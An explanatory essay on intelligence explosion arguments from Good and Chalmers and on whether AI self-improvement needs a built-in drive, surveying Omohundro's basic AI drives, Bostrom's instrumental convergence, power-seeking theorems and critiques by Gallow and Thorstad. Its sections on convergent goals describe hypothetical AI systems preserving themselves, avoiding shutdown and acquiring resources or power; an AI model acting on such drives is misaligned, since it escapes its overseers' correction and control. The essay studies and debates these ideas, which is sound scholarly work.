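# Intelligence explosion arguments and whether self-improvement requires a built-in drive

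## What is the intelligence explosion argument, and what does it assume about motives?

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI itself, in which years of advances arrive in months or less. The argument for expecting one is that designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine with enough of it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and so on. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. The idea dates from the early decades of computing. It rests on an assumption about motives as well as one about ability, because a machine that could build a better machine might have no inclination to do so.

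An intelligence explosion would be one route to a rapid takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or less. In one scenario in the *Superintelligence FAQ*, some people are still smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches average human intelligence, so they can keep testing the machines' programming. A takeoff of a few weeks would leave almost no time for that.

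### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), gave the argument its best-known form. It goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
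4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are close to true by definition. A machine that outdoes everyone at every intellectual task outdoes every engineer at engineering, and if people designed the machine, it should be able to design something better than itself. In the fourth step, Good moves from what the machine could do to what would happen. That conclusion requires the design process to repeat. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left this implicit. Something must also lead the machine to use its ability at each repetition.

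The proviso about docility does not fill this gap. Good attached it to the fifth step, where it governs whether people can safely leave inventing to the machine. He thought the explosion would follow whatever the machine's temperament. People who quote him tend to omit even this limited remark about temperament. For example, the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes the passage but stops just before the proviso.

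Good recognized that a machine might refuse to design a better one. In the next paragraph he mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this problem could be overcome, since the machine could instead acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself "out of all recognition". He had made the same point three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, but that people could get round this by letting it improve itself, for example by becoming larger.

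This reply addresses only reluctance that comes from a fear of being replaced. A machine with that fear already cares about its own future, so growth might well appeal to it. But permission to grow would not motivate a machine that is indifferent to its future and has no use for growth.

Elsewhere, Good described people supplying the motive. In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he supposed that once people have built a good enough machine, for perhaps $100 million, they can put it to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He thought the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings. In the more detailed story in his 1962 essay, engineers first build a machine with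 the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend more to reach the level of a human baby, then a little more to reach a baby Newton. They educate this machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The machine in this story does not have to want improvement, as long as it does what people ask.

In the intelligence explosion argument, a system has a motive if its behaviour steadily works toward some outcome, whether or not it feels anything. Good considered the objection that machines cannot have proper motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He answered that homing missiles already behave as if they had motives, and that machines might turn out to have feelings anyway.

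### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), turned Good's paragraph into a series of premises that a critic can deny one at a time. ("Singularity" is another name for the intelligence explosion, though some writers use it more loosely.) Chalmers distinguishes three levels. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is then:

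1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers sets generous time limits. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though he thinks years would be a reasonable guess for the later steps.

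He supports the first premise by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that people should eventually be able to simulate a brain. His support for the second relies on methods that can be extended. If a learning algorithm produces a human-level system, for example, engineers can probably improve the algorithm and get a better system. Ordinary reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but it can't be extended in this way, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent.

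The third premise is Good's, and Chalmers supports it by mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, let AI₀ be whoever or whatever made it, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between them. If each system can make another that exceeds it by at least δ, enough generations will lead to AI++. This argument assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, and it could be false. If a 10 per cent gain led to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

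In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recounts a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences offered to show the argument's weakness. If we taught someone to surpass every existing teacher, this "superteacher" could produce still better teachers, since teaching teachers is part of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would accept this conclusion. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not obviously produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and human brains set a limit. Chalmers thinks a defender can argue that AI design differs on both counts, but he regards the proportionality thesis as the key issue and was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on it. Later work has done so. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the hypothesis depends on scientifically implausible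 assumptions about growth, and Ord examines such assumptions with growth equations.

All of that concerns ability, and motive enters through the words "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacity to create intelligent systems. He deliberately keeps the definition narrow. If it covered anything that prevents an explosion, the argument would reduce to the claim that an explosion will happen unless something prevents it. With diminishing returns, for instance, the capacity itself runs out, so Chalmers classes them as a "structural obstacle" rather than a defeater. He also allows for "correlation obstacles", where some ability explodes but the abilities people care about don't keep up, as when programming skill soars and scientific skill does not.

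Chalmers sorts defeaters using a rule he gives in a footnote: someone who is able to do a thing, has enough motivation to do it and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. A baker who can make bread may fail to make any because the flour has run out or because she would rather stay in bed. Running out of flour corresponds to a situational defeater, for which Chalmers's examples are global war, a nanotechnological accident and a shortage of energy or money. Wanting to stay in bed corresponds to a motivational defeater, which covers both disinclination and active prevention.

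Motivational defeaters can arise at any stage. People might decide against building AI, or governments might forbid it. When Chalmers raised this possibility with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try to prevent the technology, since a foreign power might then get it first. Later, AI+ systems might be disinclined to create successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they are "intelligent enough to realize that creating successors is not in their interests".

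They might also stop everyone else from attempting AI+. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, one of the commentators, proposed building such a system on purpose, an "AI Nanny" that would prevent further attempts until people understood the risks. Chalmers doubted that this would work, because a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of equal intelligence, and a smarter ordinary system would probably exist by the time it was ready.

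Proponents of the intelligence explosion can reasonably reply that even if most AI+ systems declined to create greater AI+, one that greatly valued doing so would be enough. Chalmers accepts this if the willing system comes first, but if it comes later, other AI+ systems may already be in a position to control it. He considers motivational defeaters, which the formal argument sets aside by stipulation, the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters at all.

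### Why ability is not enough

Near the start of his paper, Chalmers writes that we should expect a sequence of ever more intelligent machines "if every machine in turn does what it is capable of". Proving that each machine is capable of creating a more intelligent one does not establish that it will do so.

Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of machines has a 90 per cent chance of choosing to build the next, independently of the others. The chance that the line survives ten such decisions is about 35 per cent. The real odds could be much better. If many capable systems exist, only one line has to continue, and a machine that values improvement would plausibly build successors that value it too, so the decisions would not be independent. The odds could also be worse if an early machine that declined to build a successor were powerful enough to stop the other machines from doing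 so.

Starting the process and sustaining it are separate problems. Humans may well build the first AI+, in which case human motives explain the first step. Chalmers mentions financial, intellectual and military competition. The question of whether the machines themselves need a motive arises only after that step, and only if people no longer direct the work.

The distinction between final and instrumental goals helps explain where a machine's motive could come from. Someone pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps with a final goal. For example, if a woman saves up for a train ticket to visit her sister, seeing her sister is the final goal and buying the ticket is instrumental. If her sister moved in next door, she would no longer want the ticket.

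Self-improvement could be either kind of goal for a machine, or not a goal of the machine's at all, so there are three possible explanations for why the machine keeps improving.

- **A built-in drive.** Designers put the tendency to self-improve directly into the system, as a final goal or as a fixed procedure. Chalmers's AI+ that greatly values the creation of greater AI+ has such a drive. It would go on making successors even if they were of no use for anything else.
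- **An instrumental reason.** A machine whose final goal is to cure a disease might improve itself because a more intelligent machine would find the cure sooner. MIRI expects this of superintelligent machines whatever their goals, and refers readers to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's "basic AI drives". The name is misleading, since designers need not put these drives in. The machine would arrive at them by working out what helps.
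- **People who run the loop.** Developers set AI systems the task of building better AI systems, much as Good imagined in 1959. AI companies already do a good deal of this. The writer Eryk Salvaggio, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), cites a statement by the AI company Anthropic in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged. A model in this position has to carry out the tasks it receives. It need not care whether a better model results.

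The candidates can combine. A company might start the loop for profit, and a later system might keep it going for its own reasons. Each candidate also requires different evidence. Inspecting the design could reveal a built-in drive, at least where designers wrote it down explicitly. It would not reveal an instrumental reason, which depends on the machine's goal, abilities and circumstances. Learning whether people will keep the loop running requires looking at companies and governments.

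### Three things called self-improvement

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is, which is a fair question because writers use the term for at least three different things.

A system can edit itself by rewriting its own program, or by adding hardware as Good's egotistical machine does. The original system continues in altered form, much as a person does after learning a language.

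A system can also build a successor, which may be entirely new. In Chalmers's induction, each AI creates the next. The original may keep working beside its successor, or the successor may take over its job, which the machine in Good's science fiction story wanted to avoid. It would not be inconsistent for a machine to welcome edits to itself but refuse to build a replacement.

Finally, others can improve a system. Engineers can retrain it or give it better tools without the system contributing anything. Discussions of recursive self-improvement often include such cases, even though a patient doesn't improve herself when a surgeon corrects her eyesight. Ord uses the term "very inclusively", for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and for new systems as well as edited ones. That is reasonable for his purpose, because an equation for the growth of capability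 can be the same whoever does the improving.

The difference between Good's wording and MIRI's matters a great deal for the question of motives. Good describes an ultraintelligent machine designing "better machines", while MIRI's explanation of the argument describes a machine that improves "its own intelligence" and then does so again with its improved intelligence. Readers who know only MIRI's version will naturally picture a machine that chooses to work on itself, and will look for a drive behind that choice. Good's wording fits that picture, but it fits equally well a company that tells its current model to help design and train the next one. In that case the company decides to build a successor, and the model does part of the work.

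## Why might almost any goal give a machine a reason to improve itself?

A more capable machine is usually better at whatever it is trying to do, so almost any goal may give it an instrumental reason to improve itself. Steve Omohundro made this argument in papers and talks in 2007 and 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated it in 2012 in the form most later writers discuss. Researchers have since tried to prove parts of it mathematically. Several philosophers think the argument shows much less than its supporters believe.

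### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he explained that a system need not follow a drive that contradicts its main goals, but that not following it has an economic cost.

Bostrom (2012) accepts the underlying idea in *The Superintelligent Will* but finds the word "drive" unhelpful, because it suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. We wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though most do so because it keeps them out of trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

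Omohundro gave a ten-minute version of the argument to AI researchers in March 2008 and later published it as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defines an intelligent system broadly, as one that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. The goal can be anything, and the system can have any design, such as a neural network or a theorem prover. Once the system is powerful enough, it can also change its own software or hardware. Most actions help with one task, but a better algorithm or a faster way of learning helps with every later task, so the system gets "better performance forever". A system that chooses actions by their results will therefore tend to make such changes, though it will be careful with any that might alter its goal.

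His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It would win more games if it could search through possible moves faster, so this goal gives it a reason to rewrite its search program.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within its search space, the set of possibilities its programmers defined. Rewriting the program is not a chess move, so the program will never consider it, however much computing power it has. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's argument applies only to systems whose options include changing themselves, which may be the case for an AI agent that can edit files and run code.

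Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. Self-improvement falls mostly under efficiency. Everything a system does uses space, time, matter or free energy (energy that can do useful work), so it can get more done by acquiring more of these resources or by making better use of what it has.

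The Summit talk gives examples of how a system could make better use of its resources. It could improve its algorithms and compress its data. It could keep data compressed in main memory and unpack it only in the faster cache, an optimization that Omohundro thought too complicated for human programmers to bother with. It would also rebalance its parts. If a human body had a little spare room, and a bigger heart would do more good than bigger lungs, the room should go to the heart until a bit more of either would help equally. A system would divide its hardware between memory and processing in the same way. It would keep a full record of an encounter with a tiger, because that record might save it one day, and compress or delete memories unlikely to affect any decision.

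### The rationality it assumes

Omohundro assumes that the system behaves like a rational agent in economics. Such an agent has a utility function, which scores possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. It assigns probabilities to the outcomes of each action and takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average score of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

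John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed expected utility theory in the 1940s, starting from axioms about rational choice. Omohundro recognized that an AI that had developed in some complicated way might not obey these axioms, so he argued instead that a system that violates them will be vulnerable to losses. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. Similarly, a bookmaker can offer someone with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Omohundro relies on a theorem that a system without such vulnerabilities must act as if it maximizes expected utility.

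He thought self-improvement would remove these vulnerabilities more thoroughly than evolution does. He recalled a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Evolution would correct this behaviour only if bumpers were common enough to affect how many offspring such birds had. A machine that could inspect itself could look for weaknesses in advance and fix them, if the repairs didn't take too many resources.

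Omohundro says that any rational system will want to improve itself, and that self-improvement makes systems rational. If both are true, the process will keep going once it has started, but the claims give no reason for it to start in a system that is neither rational nor improving itself. Omohundro does mention an outside pressure, since competitors have an incentive to find irrational agents and take their money.

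Bostrom also doubts that irrationality is always worth fixing. An agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that never bets, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of sorting them out. So even the argument from vulnerabilities gives a system reason to correct only the faults that are likely to harm it.

### Bostrom on cognitive enhancement

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. This makes it hard to predict what such machines would want. But according to his second thesis, instrumental convergence, some things would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: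 survival, keeping the same final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

Of the instrumental goals Bostrom lists, cognitive enhancement most directly concerns self-improvement. Better technology overlaps with it, because a software agent that found more efficient algorithms could think faster on the same hardware. Bostrom argues that better reasoning tends to lead to better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its goals. He adds that agents will tend to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the difference between how well an agent can expect to do with it and without it. This value is never negative in the idealized case, but it is zero if the information would not change any decision.

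He allows several exceptions:

- An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own.
- Intelligence has costs in time, effort, storage and processing. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.
- An agent may have a final goal that involves not knowing certain things. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a more extreme case, an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible.
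- Other agents may respond badly to an improvement. For example, they might refuse to make deals with a machine that had become much better than they are at finding loopholes.

Bostrom is most confident in his argument when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. He argues that a rational agent in that position would place a very high value on improving itself. People who worry about an intelligence explosion have roughly this situation in mind. But it is rare, and in more ordinary situations his argument gives machines a reason to improve themselves that may or may not outweigh the drawbacks.

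### A worked example

Suppose a system has a 0.60 chance of reaching its goal if it starts now and a 0.90 chance if it improves itself first. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the delay reduces the value by 0.05, then improving first is worth 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Starting now is worth 0.60, so the system gains 0.25 by improving first.

If the system already has a 0.97 chance of success, no upgrade is worthwhile. Even one that made success certain would be worth only 1.00 − 0.05 = 0.95, which is less than 0.97. In general, an upgrade is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than the loss from making it. When that loss is 0.05, no upgrade is worthwhile once the chance is above 0.95.

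Bostrom's exception for expert advice works the same way. Suppose the system with a 0.60 chance could raise it to 0.88 by consulting an expert, losing only 0.01 in the process. Consulting the expert would then be worth 0.87, more than the 0.85 it would get by improving itself, even though self-improvement would still be much better than starting at once.

An intelligence explosion needs many rounds of improvement, and a reason for the first round may not apply to the rest. Suppose each upgrade carries a penalty of 0.05 and a second one would raise the machine's chance of achieving its goal from 0.90 to 0.97.

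| Round | Value of stopping here | Value of one more upgrade | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 | Improve |
| Second | 0.90 | 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92 | Improve |
| Third | 0.97 | At most 1.00 − 0.05 = 0.95 | Stop |

This system stops after two upgrades because it has nearly achieved the most its goal allows, though it is no less rational or able to improve than before.

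Self-improvement could continue if the machine had to give up less for each improvement as it became more capable, or if its goal were open-ended. Bostrom points out that even an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources without limit if it gave up nothing by doing so, because it could always check once more that it had really made 32. A machine whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible always has more to calculate, so a faster method may always be worth finding. Almost any goal could therefore plausibly favour some self-improvement, but far fewer would favour it round after round if it required a real sacrifice.

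### What the formal results prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who both worked at MIRI, tried to give those arguments a mathematical basis in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016).

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a set of regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region, and some actions are possible only if it has certain resources. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and always follows a strategy with the highest possible total. They ask what this agent would do in a region whose state doesn't affect its score, such as one where humans might live.

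They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that may need some resources to get going but has no permanent cost and produces something new. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels take energy to make but later pay it back. The paper proves three theorems:

1. If a cheap lunch is available and doesn't interfere with the agent's best strategy elsewhere, at least one of its best strategies includes actions that produce resources in the region it doesn't care about. Another strategy that left the region alone might be equally good.
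2. If the resources from the region would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could do without them, every best strategy involves such actions.
3. The second result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as it gains more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can permanently "burn" a bit to get a unit of energy, and spend a unit of energy to turn a zero into a one. If the regions it cares about contain enough zeros, it will burn every bit, or all but one, in the region it doesn't care about.

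These results concern resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model makes it awkward to study "intelligence enhancement", because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on and so cannot modify its own mind. They suggest a crude workaround in which the agent can normally act only once every hundred turns but can act more often if it acquires certain resources. A deeper limitation is that the agent already finds the best possible strategy, so better reasoning would not help it. They suggest that a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal an incentive to become more rational, but they leave this to future work.

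The theorems lend some support to the argument for one kind of self-improvement, adding hardware. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the Earth into supercomputers so that it can search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis more efficiently. That machine becomes more capable by acquiring resources. The theorems don't cover a machine that rewrites its own reasoning.

A second group of results concerns options. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes, a standard type of model in which an agent moves between states and receives rewards. A reward function sets the reward for each state and represents the agent's goal. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.

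They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, is higher the more the agent values future rewards. V*(s, γ) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onwards if it acted perfectly, with later rewards counting for less. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. E averages over many possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

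In their main example, an agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or enter a shutdown state it can never leave. The room on the right has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, the average of one random number, and the power of either state in the right room is 2/3, the average of the larger of two. An agent that can choose between two places to stay will usually do better than one stuck in a single place.

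The main theorem applies to any reward function, not just random ones. If you shuffle its rewards among the states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the possible shuffles. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this to at least three-quarters for the two-room example, when the agent maximizes its average reward. They suggest that the proportion could be far higher in richer settings, where perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

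Neither paper's example includes self-improvement. A modeller could represent it as a door into a larger room, and the theorem might then imply that most reward functions favour going through it. But the modeller would have to assume that improvement opens up new options without closing off others, which is a large part of what Omohundro and Bostrom need to show. An agent that follows an optimal policy also has no reason to think harder, because its policy can't be improved. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend their theory from optimal policies to the ones that real systems learn.

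### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that greater intelligence, resources and so on would be useful for a machine to *have* with the claim that it would be rational for the machine to *pursue* them. Only the second is a guide to how a machine is likely to behave. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to pursue it, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway.

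In the worked example, having the upgrade raises the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.90. But the upgrade may not work, in which case the system has lost time and has a 0.60 chance of success. Attempting the upgrade is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that it works is more than one in six.

Defenders of Bostrom sometimes reply that enhancement would have little downside for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so these defenders are assuming something about what the machine wants, which the orthogonality thesis rules out. He has a point, but time and energy are useful for so many goals that an agent that needed less of them to upgrade itself would plausibly see less downside in many upgrades.

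If a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, enhancing its own cognition first would be irrational, because you would wait longer for the milk. The thesis is about what is likely, so Gallow doesn't rest his case on examples like this. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and models those desires as a random sample from all possible desires. They give a score to every complete way the world could go, and we have no reason to expect any one to score higher than another. He then asks which acts those desires would favour.

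For any two acts in a one-off decision, Sia's desires are just as likely to favour the first as the second. If her only options are to enhance her mind or carry on as she is, she is equally likely to prefer either. With more than two options, or a series of decisions, some choices become more likely than others, and Gallow finds three biases. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance and choices that give her more choices later, and in many decisions she tends to preserve her current desires.

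The last of these is easiest to see with a simple game. Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one each day, and the game ends when she takes one. The first has a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she has a four in five chance of turning it down and waiting.

Gallow finds no bias toward cognitive enhancement. If anything, he thinks Sia's preference for leaving less to chance counts against enhancement, because she can't be sure what she would choose after her mind had changed. Her liking for future choices might count in its favour. When a reader of an early draft raised the similar case of plans that involve seeking power, Gallow replied that there are more of these plans, which makes them more likely to be chosen, but that they are also less predictable, which makes them less likely to be chosen. He said he had no idea which effect would be larger.

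He also warns that a bias toward an outcome doesn't necessarily make it likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

Gallow's argument is a good reason not to treat instrumental convergence as a law that holds for every mind. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement in particular, for two reasons. First, in a one-off decision, each act has the same likely consequences whatever Sia wants. But the main benefit of enhancement is that it lets an agent choose better later, and what counts as better depends on its desires. Gallow's analysis of a series of decisions comes closer to capturing this. Second, he assumes that Sia is ideally rational, so she has little to gain from improving her reasoning. The formal results he criticizes have the same limitation.

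Second, nobody plans to give a machine random desires. Gallow calls it a fair concern that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have an arbitrary desire. He sets this concern aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms, and concludes that we need empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument for instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. One natural account is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, as in the worked example. Another judges an action by how well it fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the frightening conclusions people draw from convergence. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*,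 argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument does not affect the case for cognitive enhancement.

### Thorstad on the power-seeking theorems

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a distinction like Gallow's and adds a third claim. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" is the claim that these agents are likely to pursue them so far that their success would permanently end humanity's control of its future.

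Thorstad thinks each claim is harder to establish than the one before, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, a machine might find extra computing power useful and still not take it without permission.

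He mainly disputes the third claim, which goes beyond what an intelligence explosion requires. A machine could improve itself many times without taking power from anyone. It would have to pursue improvement persistently, but it wouldn't have to do so regardless of the consequences.

Thorstad's criticisms of the theorem by Turner and colleagues are more relevant to self-improvement. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than either room, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If real agents would behave like this, developers could avoid the danger by offering them a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states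 are all much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, which seems right. A machine would have no reason to upgrade itself to do a million more things if it had no use for any of them. We would need to know something about its goal to predict whether it would have a reason to upgrade, and the counting argument was supposed to make that unnecessary.

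Thorstad also objects to drawing conclusions about real agents from shuffled reward functions. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, so he might score these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the scores would produce someone who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder were added to the options, most ways of shuffling the scores would favour a crime. That would not make him any more likely to have preferred one, because his upbringing shaped his values, as training shapes a machine's.

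Defenders can reply that training often goes wrong. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value collecting the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will happen, but he thinks that no known case comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems.

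This dispute matters a great deal for whether powerful machines would be dangerous, but less for whether they would have a reason to improve themselves, because greater ability can be as useful for good goals as for bad ones. Thorstad notes that power in these theorems is just the ability to achieve one's goals, and that an agent might want it in order to benefit humanity or save the whales.

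## Would a system with hardcoded goals try to improve itself?

A hardcoded goal is a final goal that designers set explicitly, such as winning at chess. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, greater intelligence would help with most such goals. Some critics accept this but doubt that the machine would try to become more intelligent. They argue that a program only executes its code, and no line of that code instructs it to improve its intelligence.

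### Potential without incentive

In November 2011, XiXiDu, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, set out this objection at length. XiXiDu accepted for the sake of argument that intelligence is useful for almost any final goal, but held that general intelligence is only a potential. A machine that has it may have no incentive to use all of it, let alone increase it. On this view, designers would have to specify that incentive explicitly, just as they specify the goal.

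XiXiDu considered a human infant with as much potential for intelligence as any other but none of the drives that evolution supplied, such as seeking food, avoiding pain and caring about status. XiXiDu saw no reason to expect this child to grow into an adult who tried to get rich or rule a country.

XiXiDu's other main example is a machine whose goal is to reach Africa. If its designers haven't specified how or how soon it should get there, it might as well stay where it is and let continental drift carry it. People would find this stupid, but only because they are in a hurry. Similarly, a machine with the goal of making paperclips could wait for some to form through random fluctuations. On this view, speed and efficiency matter to a machine only if its designers make them part of the goal.

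XiXiDu also asked at what level of general intelligence a chess program would begin to improve its chess without limit. One reader answered "Never", unless something outside the program supplied a motive.

The objection is particularly awkward for people who worry about AI risk, who usually say that friendliness to humans is too complicated to arise in a machine by accident, so someone has to design it. Recursive self-improvement is also complicated, so XiXiDu wondered why anyone expects it to appear without a designer.

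### Finding means that nobody listed

Other readers replied that an intelligent system works out for itself how to reach its goals. Programmers tell a chess program that checkmate wins the game, and a good program finds sacrifices that they would never have considered. A more general planner could find self-improvement in the same way, as long as it is able to improve itself.

One reader made a point that partly supports XiXiDu. A programmer can't just write "maximize f(x)" and expect something to happen. Someone also has to write a search method, such as trying a thousand random values of x and keeping the best, but they don't need to know what the search will find.

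This also explains why self-improvement and friendliness differ. A search for ways to reach Africa would turn up ships and might turn up better route-planning software, because both would help. It would turn up kindness to people only if kindness helped with the journey. Greater ability is useful for many goals unrelated to ability, while friendliness is mainly useful to a machine that depends on people's goodwill.

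Readers pointed out that a program that waits for continental drift is indistinguishable from one that does nothing. Such programs exist, but nobody would pay a team of engineers to write one. People build machines to solve problems and usually want the solution soon, so speed is one of the first things they ask for. This is a good reply in practice, but the readers who make it concede that the reason to hurry comes from the designers. One reader even expected an AI written by people to contain a function that checks for possible optimizations, which would in effect be a built-in drive.

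The risk of breaking down also gives a machine a reason to hurry, without its designers having to supply one. A reader imagined a machine with a 0.00001 per cent chance of breaking down in any given year. If being in Africa is worth 100, then setting off now is worth 100 and waiting a year is worth 99.99999. Almost any drawback to hurrying would outweigh that difference. But continental drift is very slow, and if the machine waited ten million years for it, the same risk would add up to about a 63 per cent chance of never arriving.

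A machine with unlimited patience wouldn't necessarily be idle either. Another reader suggested that a machine with an infinite planning horizon might begin by making sure that it and Africa both survived, for example by building defences against meteorites. I.J. Good's intelligence explosion would suit such a machine, which loses nothing by delay and so can do any amount of preparation. XiXiDu's example works only if the machine is already certain to arrive and so has no need to prepare.

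Other readers did not dispute the objection but replied, as Chalmers's proponents do, that a single system that tried to improve itself could be enough. If each of 200 systems had a 1 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one would try is about 87 per cent. This assumes the systems are independent, but real ones often share designs and training methods. If XiXiDu's objection is right about a design, it applies to every copy of that design.

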